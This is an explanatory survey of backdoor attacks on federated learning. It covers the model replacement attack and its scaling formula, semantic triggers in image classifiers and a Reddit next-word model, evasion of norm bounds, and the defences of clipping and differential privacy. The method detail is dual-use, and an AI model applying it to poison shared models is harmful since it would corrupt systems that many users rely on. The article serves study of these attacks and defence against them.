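# Backdoor attacks on federated learning: how they are planted, triggered and detected

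## What a backdoor is and how federated training works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. For example, a company can train a phone keyboard to guess the next word by running the training on users' phones and collecting only the results, without collecting their messages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

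In a backdoor attack on such a system, one or more participants send in results that teach the shared model a second behaviour. The model works as expected on most inputs, but the attacker picks a kind of input and the answer the model will give to it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) described the first attack of this sort. Its examples include an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and a keyboard that finishes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose.

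### The learning problem

A model receives each input as a list of numbers called features, such as the floor area and number of rooms of a house, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The rule that turns features into a prediction is called the hypothesis, written h. It contains adjustable numbers called weights, which are chosen during training. One of the simplest useful hypotheses is the linear one, h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features and w₁ and w₂ are weights. A neural network also turns features into a prediction, but its formula is more complicated and can have millions of weights or more.

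Choosing weights takes examples with known answers, plus a loss, which measures how far the predictions fall from those answers. For numerical predictions the usual loss is the mean squared error:

loss = (1/n) · Σ (h(xⱼ) − yⱼ)²

Here n is the number of examples and yⱼ is the right answer for example j. For each weight, gradient descent calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats both steps.

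In federated learning the examples lie in local datasets, one for each client (a participant that trains on its own data). If client k holds nₖ of the n examples, and Fₖ is the average loss on those, then the quantity to make small is

f(w) = Σ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ(w)

which is simply the loss on all the data pooled together. Nobody can compute it in one place, because nobody holds the pool.

### One round of federated averaging

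A server coordinates the work and keeps the shared model, called the global model. Training proceeds in rounds, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues write a round like this. The server picks m of the n clients at random and sends them the current global model Gₜ. Each chosen client i starts from that copy, runs gradient descent over its own data for a few passes, and ends up with a local model Lᵢ. It sends back the difference Lᵢ − Gₜ, its update. The server combines the updates:

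Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − Gₜ)

The sum runs over the m chosen clients, and η is a step size that the server sets. When η = n/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m and the new global model is the plain average of the local models, which is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. A smaller η moves the global model only part of the way toward that average.

The factor in front of the sum sets how much weight an attacker's update gets. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these attacks, uses 100 clients in its main image task, 10 of which train in each round. Under plain averaging, each of those 10 updates has a weight of one tenth, whereas with η = 1 it would have a weight of one hundredth.

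McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the size of its dataset, in line with the formula for f. Researchers studying attacks often use equal weights instead because, as Dao and colleagues explain, a malicious client could exaggerate how much data it has to gain more influence.

McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit classifiers, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average performed badly when the classifiers had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. This is why the server begins every round by sending all participating clients the same model. The scheme also reduces traffic because clients do more work between messages. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent.

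Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that clients keep updating a federated model throughout its deployment, even after it performs well, so a malicious client can always wait until the server selects it.

### What the server cannot see

The server receives a long list of numbers from each client, but it does not receive the data or monitor the training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that existing frameworks do not check that a client has trained correctly. Two features of federated learning also make it difficult to detect foul play by looking for an update unlike the rest.

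Honest clients' updates differ because their data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. If all the examples were assigned to clients at random, each local loss Fₖ would on average equal the overall loss f, and honest updates would point in roughly the same direction. Real clients' data are non-IID because, for example, each phone holds one person's messages. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID case as the one in which Fₖ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f. Local models overfit their small datasets and diverge, and averaging offsets these differences. An unusual update may therefore come from an attacker or from somebody who writes in an unusual dialect. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than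 200 papers, lists non-IID data among the conditions that make poisoning easier, because an attacker can exploit the skew.

The other obstacle, a protocol called secure aggregation, is deliberate. It exists because updates leak private data, sometimes directly. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a word predictor with at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary that changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees the update can tell which of those words the user typed. Since FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates, they designed the protocol to give the server nothing else.

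In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 1. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on −12, and the second and third on 7. The first sends 3 + 40 − 12 = 31, the second sends 5 − 40 + 7 = −28, and the third sends 1 + 12 − 7 = 6. The server adds these and gets 9, which is 3 + 5 + 1. In the real protocol, the masks are whole vectors and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked update looks like noise.

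When a phone loses its connection, its masks fail to cancel. Clients therefore give each other fragments of their secrets in advance, so that those still connected can jointly rebuild what the server needs to remove the leftover masks. The protocol works with up to a third of the clients dropping out. For about a thousand clients and a million weights, it uses 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates without masks.

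Secure aggregation protects clients from a server that tries to inspect their updates, but it does not protect the model from a client that sends a poisoned update. The threat models of Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all users follow the protocol honestly. A poisoned update is added to the sum with the others, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that secure aggregation helps the attacker because the server can neither notice the update nor trace it. Many defences inspect updates one at a time, and Dao and colleagues accordingly assume a server that can see all updates unencrypted. A system that runs secure aggregation in its basic form cannot use those defences.

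### A backdoor, defined

Let R be the backdoor region, meaning the set of inputs the attacker cares about, and let τ(x) be the output the attacker wants for an input x in R. A model has a backdoor when two things hold together:

1. its loss on ordinary data is about as low as that of an honestly trained model;
2. h(x) = τ(x) for all, or nearly all, x in R.

The trigger is the feature that puts an input into R. Some papers define R by a test that an input passes or fails. Others, such as *CatBack* (2025), on tabular data, define it by a function that stamps a pattern onto any clean input. The function suits stickers and pixel patterns, but the test is more general. It also covers what Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a natural feature, such as the colour of a car, and nobody has to alter the input. Definitions have barely changed over the years, and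 *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still uses the same two properties.

The two conditions can conflict. If 5% of ordinary inputs fall in R and the attacker wants a wrong answer for all of them, an otherwise perfect model loses five percentage points of accuracy, and somebody will probably notice. The attacker therefore wants a region that contains few or no ordinary inputs.

A model with two features shows why such regions exist. Take h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that every data point in every local dataset has x₂ = 0 and the right answer is always 2x₁. The term w₂x₂ is then always zero, so the loss depends only on w₁. Setting w₁ = 2 brings the loss to zero, whatever the value of w₂.

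The models with w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 10 both output 2 on the input (1, 0), and no test on data like the training data can distinguish them. On the input (1, 1), the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 12. An attacker who wants the output there to be 50 sets w₂ = 48. The backdoor region is the set of inputs with x₂ ≠ 0, and x₂ is the trigger.

Gradient descent on the honest clients' data will not correct this. The slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is an average of terms that each contain the factor x₂, which is zero throughout that data, so the slope is exactly zero and training does not change w₂. That would be different if an honest client had examples where x₂ is not zero. It would also be different if the loss included a penalty on large weights, as it does in many training methods, because the penalty would pull w₂ back towards zero. Neural networks are far more flexible than this model,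 so they have more room for behaviour that the ordinary data does not determine.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had already done much the same thing to real image classifiers, in ordinary centralised training. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-back images. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and added copies with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and false labels. They had verified that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so the pixel corresponds to x₂. Across all 90 pairs of true and false digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label on at most 0.09% of the marked images. They then trained a road-sign detector to read stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs, which it did more than 90%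 of the time. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

### Two neighbouring attacks

Backdoor attacks differ from untargeted poisoning, where the attacker corrupts training to make the model bad in general or to stop it from converging. In the two-feature model, that would mean spoiling w₁. The damage is large, and the first accuracy test reveals it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies backdoor poisoning as a violation of integrity and attacks that degrade the whole model as violations of availability.

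The same taxonomy classes both evasion and backdoors as attacks on integrity. Evasion uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters after training so that an untampered model gets them wrong. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, adversarial examples exploit the existing boundaries between classes, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argue that backdoors with a pixel pattern are strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to poison the training and later alter the image, when altering the image would have been enough. Gu and colleagues had partly answered this. They saw adversarial examples as something like bugs, which better training might one day remove, whereas a backdoor relies on what neural networks are meant to do, which is to treat inputs with a particular property in a particular way. Their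 attacker can also choose the trigger freely and so make it less noticeable. That seems right, but the attacker still needs access to each input. Semantic backdoors avoid the objection because the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to visibly deface hundreds of billboards. With a backdoor in the shared model, every car makes the mistake with no further effort from anyone.

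### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers report one number for each half of the definition. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. *FL-PBM* (2026) and most other papers use these two measures, sometimes under other names such as main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy.

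A clean model's ASR can be above zero. If a test puts the trigger on images from ten equally common classes, including the target class, a model that is unaffected by the trigger and classifies every image correctly still scores 10%. An ASR is therefore more informative when reported with the ASR of an unattacked model. Clean accuracy also needs a baseline, because it fluctuates from round to round when data is non-IID. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of video surveillance models, found a natural fluctuation of 2 to 3 points, so it counted an attack as stealthy if it reduced clean accuracy by less than 5 points.

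Honest clients keep training after the attacker leaves, so a backdoor can fade. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) introduced lifespan as a measure of how long a backdoor lasts, defined as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves for which the ASR stays above a threshold, which the paper sets at 50%. The paper's text ends the lifespan the first time the ASR drops below the threshold, but its formula uses the last round in which the ASR is above it. These definitions give the same lifespan for a backdoor that fades steadily, but may give very different ones if the ASR repeatedly crosses the threshold. *STAIN-FL* removes the ambiguity by requiring the ASR to fall below the threshold and stay there, and uses five thresholds from 50% to 20%. The length of the test also limits the lifespan it can measure. Dao and colleagues continue training for 300 rounds after the attack,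 so a backdoor that still works at the end is known only to last at least that long.

Researchers differ on how long a backdoor needs to last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call an attack successful if the backdoor works well for even a single round. They compare it to a software vulnerability, which is dangerous even though someone will patch it later. Zhang and colleagues care about whether the backdoor survives until the model is deployed.

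### What the attacker controls

The threat model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out is still close to standard. The attacker fully controls one or several clients, such as phones whose learning software is infected with malware. It chooses the data, learning rate, number of passes and loss function for training on those clients. It can also edit the resulting weights before submitting them, and change its approach from one round to the next. It does not control how the server combines the updates or how honest clients train. Dao and colleagues add that the attacker does not know which combining rule the server uses.

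In older work on data poisoning, the attacker typically corrupts a sizeable share of the training data but has no control over how the model is trained. In federated learning, the attacker fully controls training, but only on a few machines. Zhang and colleagues assume less than 1% of devices. Dao and colleagues assume 10% of all clients, which is high for a system with millions of phones but more plausible for a consortium of hospitals.

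In the two-feature model, averaging dilutes the attacker's update. Suppose ten clients all train in every round, and the global model starts at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0. Nine are honest and already fit their data, so their updates are zero. The tenth, the attacker, trains its copy to w₂ = 10 and sends in the difference. After averaging, w₂ is 1, and the input (1, 1) gives 3 instead of the 12 the attacker wanted. If the attacker repeats this, it closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round, and after ten rounds w₂ is about 6.5. It could also multiply its update by ten and finish in one round, which is the idea behind the 2018 attack. After the attacker leaves, w₂ stays where it is because the honest clients' updates are still zero.

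In practice, some honest clients usually have at least a little data relevant to the backdoor region. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, states that the basic approach of training a backdoored model locally and submitting it does not work in the federated setting.

### Linear regression on real data

*Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (Simonov, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested how far the linear case applies to real data. One dataset contained about 1,100 houses and their prices, and the other contained 4,683 patients and their doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. All prices and doses were on a scale from 0 to 1. The trigger was a combination of ordinary value ranges across many features, with no feature altered. The attacker changed only the prices or doses of training points within those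 ranges, for instance by raising them to the highest value in the dataset.

The attack worked within limits in centralised training, where Simonov poisoned between roughly 1% and 6% of the data. On house prices, the mean squared error in the backdoor region reached almost 0.14, a typical miss of more than a third of the price range. But the error on clean houses also rose, and the backdoor error was only about three times as large. A linear model cannot change its predictions in one region alone, so when real data falls in the backdoor region, the attacker has to shift the whole model. On the larger warfarin dataset, the best trigger gave an error of 0.3, while the error on clean patients never exceeded 0.02.

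The federated version had ten clients, of whom one to six were malicious. Simonov first gave the attackers all the training points from the backdoor region, so honest clients never saw any, much as in the two-feature example. With five attackers, the average predicted warfarin dose in the region rose by as much as 450%, while the error on clean patients stayed below 0.01. A single attacker raised the dose by at least 80%. The attack had less effect on house prices. Five attackers doubled the predicted price, and one barely changed it.

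Simonov then spread the points from the region evenly over all ten clients, calling this setup more realistic. The attack weakened on both datasets. It still had some effect on warfarin doses with two or more attackers, but a lone attacker, with a tenth of the region's data and a tenth of the influence on the shared model, had almost no effect.

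## 2018: a single participant replaces the shared model

The obvious attack on federated averaging, training on bad data, mostly fails. The attacker mixes backdoor examples with its chosen labels into its ordinary local data, trains as instructed and sends the result to the server. Gu and colleagues had shown that this works well when one party does all the training. In federated learning, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, averaging cancels most of the attacker's contribution, and the honest clients' later training erases the rest.

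### Dilution and erasure

In the two-feature model with ten clients, averaging cut the attacker's w₂ = 10 to 1, but w₂ then stayed at 1 because no honest client had data with x₂ ≠ 0. If each honest client also has a few examples of the input (0, 1), whose correct output is 0, honest training pulls w₂ back towards zero, because the model's output on that input is w₂ itself. Suppose honest training halves w₂ in each round. If the attacker stops after one attempt, w₂ falls from 1 to about 0.03 in five rounds. If the attacker returns w₂ = 10 in every round, each new average is 1 + 0.45 times the previous w₂, which levels off at about 1.8. The model's output on the input (1, 1) then never exceeds about 3.8, while the attacker wanted 12.

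Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues saw the same failure in a neural network in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018). They used ten clients and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tried to make the global model classify one image of a sandal as a sneaker. In centralised training, about 50 poisoned examples can be enough to cause such a targeted error. Their malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the image to its data, and the global model still didn't make the error.

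Poisoned data can plant a backdoor if enough clients keep training on it, but a lone attacker needs another method. Dao and colleagues had a tenth of all clients train on images with a fixed pixel pattern whenever the server selected them. After 300 rounds, the attack success rate was about 58% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Replacing the global model

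The method that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, which they named model replacement, starts from the server's own formula. Let X be the complete backdoored model that the attacker would like everyone to have. Write A for the update the attacker sends and H for the sum of the honest clients' updates in the same round. The server computes

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η/n) · (A + H)

where n is again the total number of clients and η the server's step size. The attacker wants Gₜ₊₁ to equal X. Putting X on the left and solving for A gives

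A = (n/η) · (X − Gₜ) − H

The attacker knows Gₜ, because the server has just sent it, and it knows X, because it trained X. It doesn't know H, since the honest clients are training at the same moment. But H is small once the global model has nearly converged, so the attacker drops it and sends

A = (n/η) · (X − Gₜ)

In other words, it trains a backdoored model, takes the difference from the global model and multiplies that difference by n/η. Putting this back into the server's formula shows what the attacker loses by ignoring H:

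Gₜ₊₁ = X + (η/n) · H

The new global model is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' update from that round. If that update is small, the backdoor remains.

Two papers give different reasons why H should be small. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which later reused the method, assumes that every honest client returns nearly the same model it received. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume only that, near convergence, the local models' deviations from the global model mostly cancel when the server adds them up. Each deviation may still be large, because each local model fits a single client's distinctive data. This weaker assumption is enough because the derivation involves only the sum.

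In the ten-client example, n = 10 and η = 1, so the attacker multiplies its update by ten. This is equivalent to submitting a model with w₂ = 100, and the average w₂ is 10 after one round. Scaling does not stop later honest training from erasing the backdoor. If honest training still halves w₂ each round, w₂ falls to 5 one round later.

The factor depends on m, the number of clients who train in a given round, only through η. Under plain averaging η = n/m, so the factor is m. For servers that weight each client by the size of its dataset, *Attack of the Tails* gives the factor as the amount of data held by all the round's participants divided by the amount the attacker holds. An attacker who doesn't know n and η can approach a workable factor by trial over several rounds.

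X has to be a good model because it will replace the shared one. The attacker therefore starts from Gₜ and trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, which teaches the model to tell them apart. To make X look ordinary, the attacker can also add a penalty during training for anything a server screening the updates would find unusual.

### Cars and keyboards

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. For image classification, they divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. They tested three versions of the attack, using green cars (30 images in the dataset), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). Only the attacker had training images of these cars.

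The server used η = 1, so the scaling factor n/η was 100. Each of the ten updates had a weight of one hundredth, so together they moved the global model only a tenth of the way to the average of the local models. The attacker had to compensate for this small step as well as for the nine other clients.

The second task was to predict the next word in posts on Reddit, a discussion site. Each client was one of 83,293 users, who had 247 posts on average, and the server picked 100 clients per round. The attacker chose the beginning of a sentence and the word that should follow it. One trigger was "pasta from Astoria is", to be completed with "delicious", and another was "search online using", to be completed with "Bing". The attacker put the trigger sentence at the end of many passages, so that the model would learn it in varied contexts, and counted only the error on the last word during training.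 With η set to 800, the exact factor is 83,293/800, or about 104, which the researchers rounded to 100.

In the basic test, one malicious client took part in one round. The next global model gave the attacker's answer on almost 100% of the triggered inputs, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. The attack success rate then declined over the following rounds, faster for some backdoors than for others. Data poisoning without scaling failed to introduce the backdoor at all.

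The figure for images comes from a narrow test. For each kind of car, the researchers held back three photographs, then rotated and cropped them to make 1,000 test images. The result is good evidence that the backdoor entered the model, but weaker evidence that the model would classify any green car as a bird.

Another experiment gave the attacker more clients, had the server select clients at random for 100 rounds, and measured the average attack success rate over those rounds. When several malicious clients were selected for the same round, they split the update so that the parts added up to one backdoored model. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. The small step size slows the data poisoner, but it slows the honest clients' corrections by the same factor.

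On Reddit, 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, were enough for an average ASR of 50%. For comparison, the model's accuracy on ordinary next words is at most about 20%. To match this ASR, a data poisoner would need 400 of the 80,000 clients (0.5%) according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5%, or about 2,000, according to its results section. Data poisoning therefore requires either 50 or 250 times as many clients as model replacement.

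Eight clients among 83,293 would together be selected about once in 100 rounds. An average of 50% is therefore possible only because the backdoor stays in the model long after a single attack.

### Timing, scaling and ten backdoors at once

The derivation works best when H is small, so the attack should do better late in training. This happened in a Reddit run of 10,000 rounds, where backdoors planted in the first rounds soon vanished and those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that early in training, all clients learn the same things, such as frequent words, so their updates add up to a large step that overwrites the weights holding the backdoor. Later updates reflect what is particular to each client, so they largely cancel out.

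The attacker cannot choose when the server selects it, but it does not need a precise scaling factor. On the word task, a factor of 100 brought the ASR to 100%, as the formula predicts, and smaller factors still gave a high ASR. Smaller factors probably work because the model's top suggestion is the highest-scoring word, so the attacker only has to move the model far enough for its word to come first. Scaling well beyond 100 did not ruin the global model's accuracy on the main task either.

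A smaller scaling factor also helps the attacker by making the update shorter. Length here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. The choice of backdoor also affects the length. The researchers trained several variants of the Astoria sentence and scaled each update by 80. The original sentence produced an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" cut the length to 26.7, and replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. A rare trigger followed by a common word produces the shortest update, since the model has less to unlearn about the trigger and already tends to suggest the word.

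One update can contain several backdoors. The researchers put all ten of their trigger sentences into the attacker's training data and trained the local model until it reached 95% accuracy on each. After a single scaled update, the global model completed each sentence with an ASR of at least 90%, and its accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%. The update had a larger norm than it would have had with one backdoor.

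### Triggers that occur on their own

The cars and the sentences are semantic backdoors, so the attacker needs no access to the input at inference time. Anyone can supply the trigger by photographing a green car or typing "search online using" on a phone. In the two-feature model, inputs with x₂ ≠ 0 already exist but are rare or missing in the clients' training data.

The attacker can also choose who sets off the backdoor. A car colour can trigger it without any action by the attacker, while a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns will trigger it only in scenes the attacker arranges. Even then, the attacker changes the physical scene and does not edit the digital image.

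The drawback of a natural trigger for the attacker is that a feature common enough to affect many people's inputs will probably also appear in honest clients' data, with the right labels. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by keeping the backdoor cars out of the honest clients' training data. They state that the attack still succeeds when honest clients have similar images, but that the backdoor then fades from the global model faster. They suspect this is why the backdoor for green cars, which look more like the honest clients' cars, did not last as long as the one for striped walls.

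They also planted a pixel pattern to compare their results with those of Gu and colleagues. Model replacement worked, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train X, compared with 640 for the semantic backdoors. With fewer images, X overfitted and classified most images as birds. Data poisoning without scaling left the ASR at its 10% baseline.

### The attack of Bhagoji and colleagues

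The first version of the model replacement paper appeared in July 2018. In November, Bhagoji and colleagues, at Princeton and IBM, published an attack that used the same arithmetic. Their malicious client trains on a picture of a sandal labeled "sneaker" and then multiplies its update by ten, the number of clients. They call this scaling explicit boosting. All ten clients took part in every round, and their data was IID. After three rounds the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it later reached good accuracy on the other pictures.

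This attack starts at the beginning of training, when model replacement is weakest. In a stealthier version, the malicious client also trains on its ordinary data but multiplies only the part of its update aimed at the sandal, whereas model replacement multiplies the whole difference, including what the client learned from ordinary data. Bhagoji and colleagues call model replacement ineffective before the global model has converged, and they found that boosting an entire data-poisoned update made the global model worse. The formula for Gₜ₊₁ suggests that this happens because the global model becomes roughly X and inherits X's faults, which may be numerous if X was trained on one client's data in the middle of training.

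The two groups disagree about how their attacks are related. Bhagoji and colleagues describe the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues as concurrent and independent. In the 2019 version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the rival attack as a modification of their own that raises the learning rate on the backdoor examples. They argue that this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill as it trains on another, so the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain the backdoor. They recommend instead training with a low learning rate, to find a backdoored model close to the current global model, and then multiplying the difference between the two.

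Their description is only partly right. In the basic version of explicit boosting, the client also trains first and then multiplies the finished update. The description fits the stealthier version better, where the client multiplies the loss on the chosen image during training. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as a higher learning rate on that image.

Bhagoji and colleagues did see some forgetting. When the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, the backdoor was absent in some rounds with only honest clients, although it was present at the end of training. But these runs lasted at most 50 rounds, and backdoors planted by model replacement also fade quickly that early in training. The two groups' experiments differ in dataset, network and timing, so they cannot show that the learning rate is the cause.

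Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue more convincingly that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack does less. It targets a single picture, while theirs targets a whole class of scenes or every text that ends in a certain phrase. Bhagoji and colleagues did try ten pictures at once. The basic attack succeeded but made the global model less accurate, and they avoided this only with a version that alternates between the attack and ordinary training.

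### Model replacement in later tests

Model replacement still works against a server that only averages. Dao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. In their attack, which they call single-shot, all the malicious clients, a tenth of the total, attack together in one round. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also uses "single-shot" to refer to the number of rounds and allows several attackers.

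On Reddit, Dao and colleagues again gave the attacker control of a tenth of the clients, for 200 rounds. The attack success rate rose above 95% and stayed there for the 200 rounds they observed afterwards. This confirms that the method is powerful, but it does not retest the claim that eight malicious clients are enough, because the attacker had thousands.

The attack depends on scaling up the attacker's update, which also makes it vulnerable to defenses that limit update length, because the scaled update is up to 100 times longer than the attacker's training alone would make it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could blunt the attack with added noise and norm clipping, in which the server shrinks every overlong update to a set bound, but only at settings that also hurt the main task. Clipping worked better in Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where it cut the ASR of the single-shot attack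 from 99.4% to zero.

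## 2019 onwards: limiting how far one update can move the model

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) argued in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that a server can substantially weaken backdoor attacks by capping the length of every update, a simple measure that requires no knowledge of the backdoor.

### Norm clipping

For an update Δ and a bound M, the server uses the following in place of Δ:

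Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length. The server leaves an update unchanged if its length is at most M, and otherwise shrinks it to length M without changing its direction. With M = 5, the update (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). The server could instead discard updates longer than M. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows M and never exceeds it, so in their setting the two rules have the same effect.

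If the server clips each update to norm M and averages m of them, k malicious updates can move the global model by at most kM/m per round. Clipping therefore stops an attacker who can submit only one update, but it stops one who submits every round only if training on honest clients' data counteracts the change. In the two-feature model with ten clients, the attacker submitted w₂ = 100 to bring the average to 10. With M = 2, it can add only 0.2 per round. If each honest client's training halves w₂ every round, w₂ levels off at about 0.44, and the input (1, 1) gives 2.44 instead of 12. If no honest client has data with x₂ ≠ 0, honest training doesn't reduce w₂, and it reaches 10 in 50 rounds.

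Sun and colleagues tested clipping on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. The server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s only when certain people had written them. Each of these people counted as one backdoor task, and the main test used 30 tasks, or about 300 images in total. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s.

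One attacker took part in each round, which corresponds to attackers making up 3.3% of all clients. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Limiting update length to 3 mitigated the attack and hardly affected the main task, but a limit of 5 did not mitigate it. The margin is narrow, and Sun and colleagues give no method for finding the right value.

They also found that the attack depends heavily on the attacker's share of the clients. Even without clipping, it weakened as that share fell below 1%. Adding more backdoor tasks also made the attack harder, because the model has to learn more exceptions and honest clients hold more examples that correct them.

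This seems to contradict the Reddit result, where eight clients out of 83,293 were enough. The choice of backdoor probably explains the difference. Sun and colleagues chose one that honest training works against, since every honest client writes 7s, whereas hardly anyone writes the Reddit phrase "pasta from Astoria is".

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the EMNIST experiment and extended it to text. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with a bound of 10. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by mood, a bound of 15 reduced the attack success rate to about 43%.

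### Choosing the bound

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested the bound more systematically in *RoFL*, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. A bound of 4 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped every one-round attack they tried on common kinds of input, including three methods that adapt to the bound. When one attacker took part in every round, a bound of 5 on CIFAR-10 still kept the backdoor out, while 30 was too loose and 1 slowed training because it cut too much from honest clients' updates. The corresponding values on the digits were 1, 10 and 0.1.

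The right bound on an update's length depends on the model and the data. It also changes during training, because honest updates shrink as the model converges and a fixed bound becomes looser relative to them. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have each client report the length of its update, and set the bound at 1.5 times the median. A single dishonest client could make a mean arbitrarily high, but the median stays within the range of honest values as long as most clients are honest. On CIFAR-10 this gave bounds between 1.96 and 2.81, which stopped the attack without slowing training.

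The protection weakens as the share of attackers grows. With the median rule on digits, the attack success rate stayed near zero when attackers made up 6.6% of a round's clients, but passed 50% when they made up 26.7%. These results are all for attacks on common inputs. An attacker who picks rare inputs and takes part in many rounds can succeed while keeping each update within the bound.

### Noise and differential privacy

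Sun and colleagues' other measure was to add a little random noise after clipping. The server computes

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (1/m) · Σ clip(Δᵢ) + noise

where the noise is a separate draw from a normal distribution for each weight. (They weighted clients by the size of their datasets, which this formula leaves out.) They used a bound of 5, which had failed by itself, and the noise mitigated the attack without much harm to the main task. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but its graph gives 0.025 as the standard deviation. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose, and the noise is about six times stronger on the first reading. In the replication on EMNIST, clipping at 5 plus noise cut the attack success rate to 16%, from 88% with no defence.

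Noise probably hurts the backdoor more than the main task because honest clients retrain the model on the main task in every round, while only the attacker retrains it on the backdoor.

Clipping followed by noise is the standard way to train with differential privacy, a guarantee that no one person's data can change the result much. For a federated model, take any client and any set S of possible final models. Training is ε-differentially private if

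P(final model in S, with the client) ≤ e^ε · P(final model in S, without the client)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A small ε means strong privacy, because someone who sees the model can hardly tell whether the client took part. Practical systems usually allow a small extra probability δ as well.

Differential privacy also limits backdoors when there are few attackers, because S can be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor. Suppose training without the attacker would produce such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1, one malicious client can multiply that probability by at most e, to 2.7%. For k clients acting together, the factor is e^(kε), so the limit for five attackers is 148%, which rules nothing out. The server would have to add more noise to restore a useful limit, but noise and clipping restrict honest clients with unusual data just as much as attackers.

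Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested this combination in 2018, on the Reddit task with 1,000 clients per round. The server has to tell every client the clipping bound, so the attacker scaled its update to fit. The attack remained effective when the attacker held 50 of the 1,000 places in a single round, but it worked much better for some trigger sentences than for others. At a bound of 15, five of the ten sentences dropped out because their backdoored models exceeded it. Noise weakened the attack less than clipping did. The attack success rate was still 25% at a noise level of 0.1, and only settings that also hurt performance on the main task stopped the attack.

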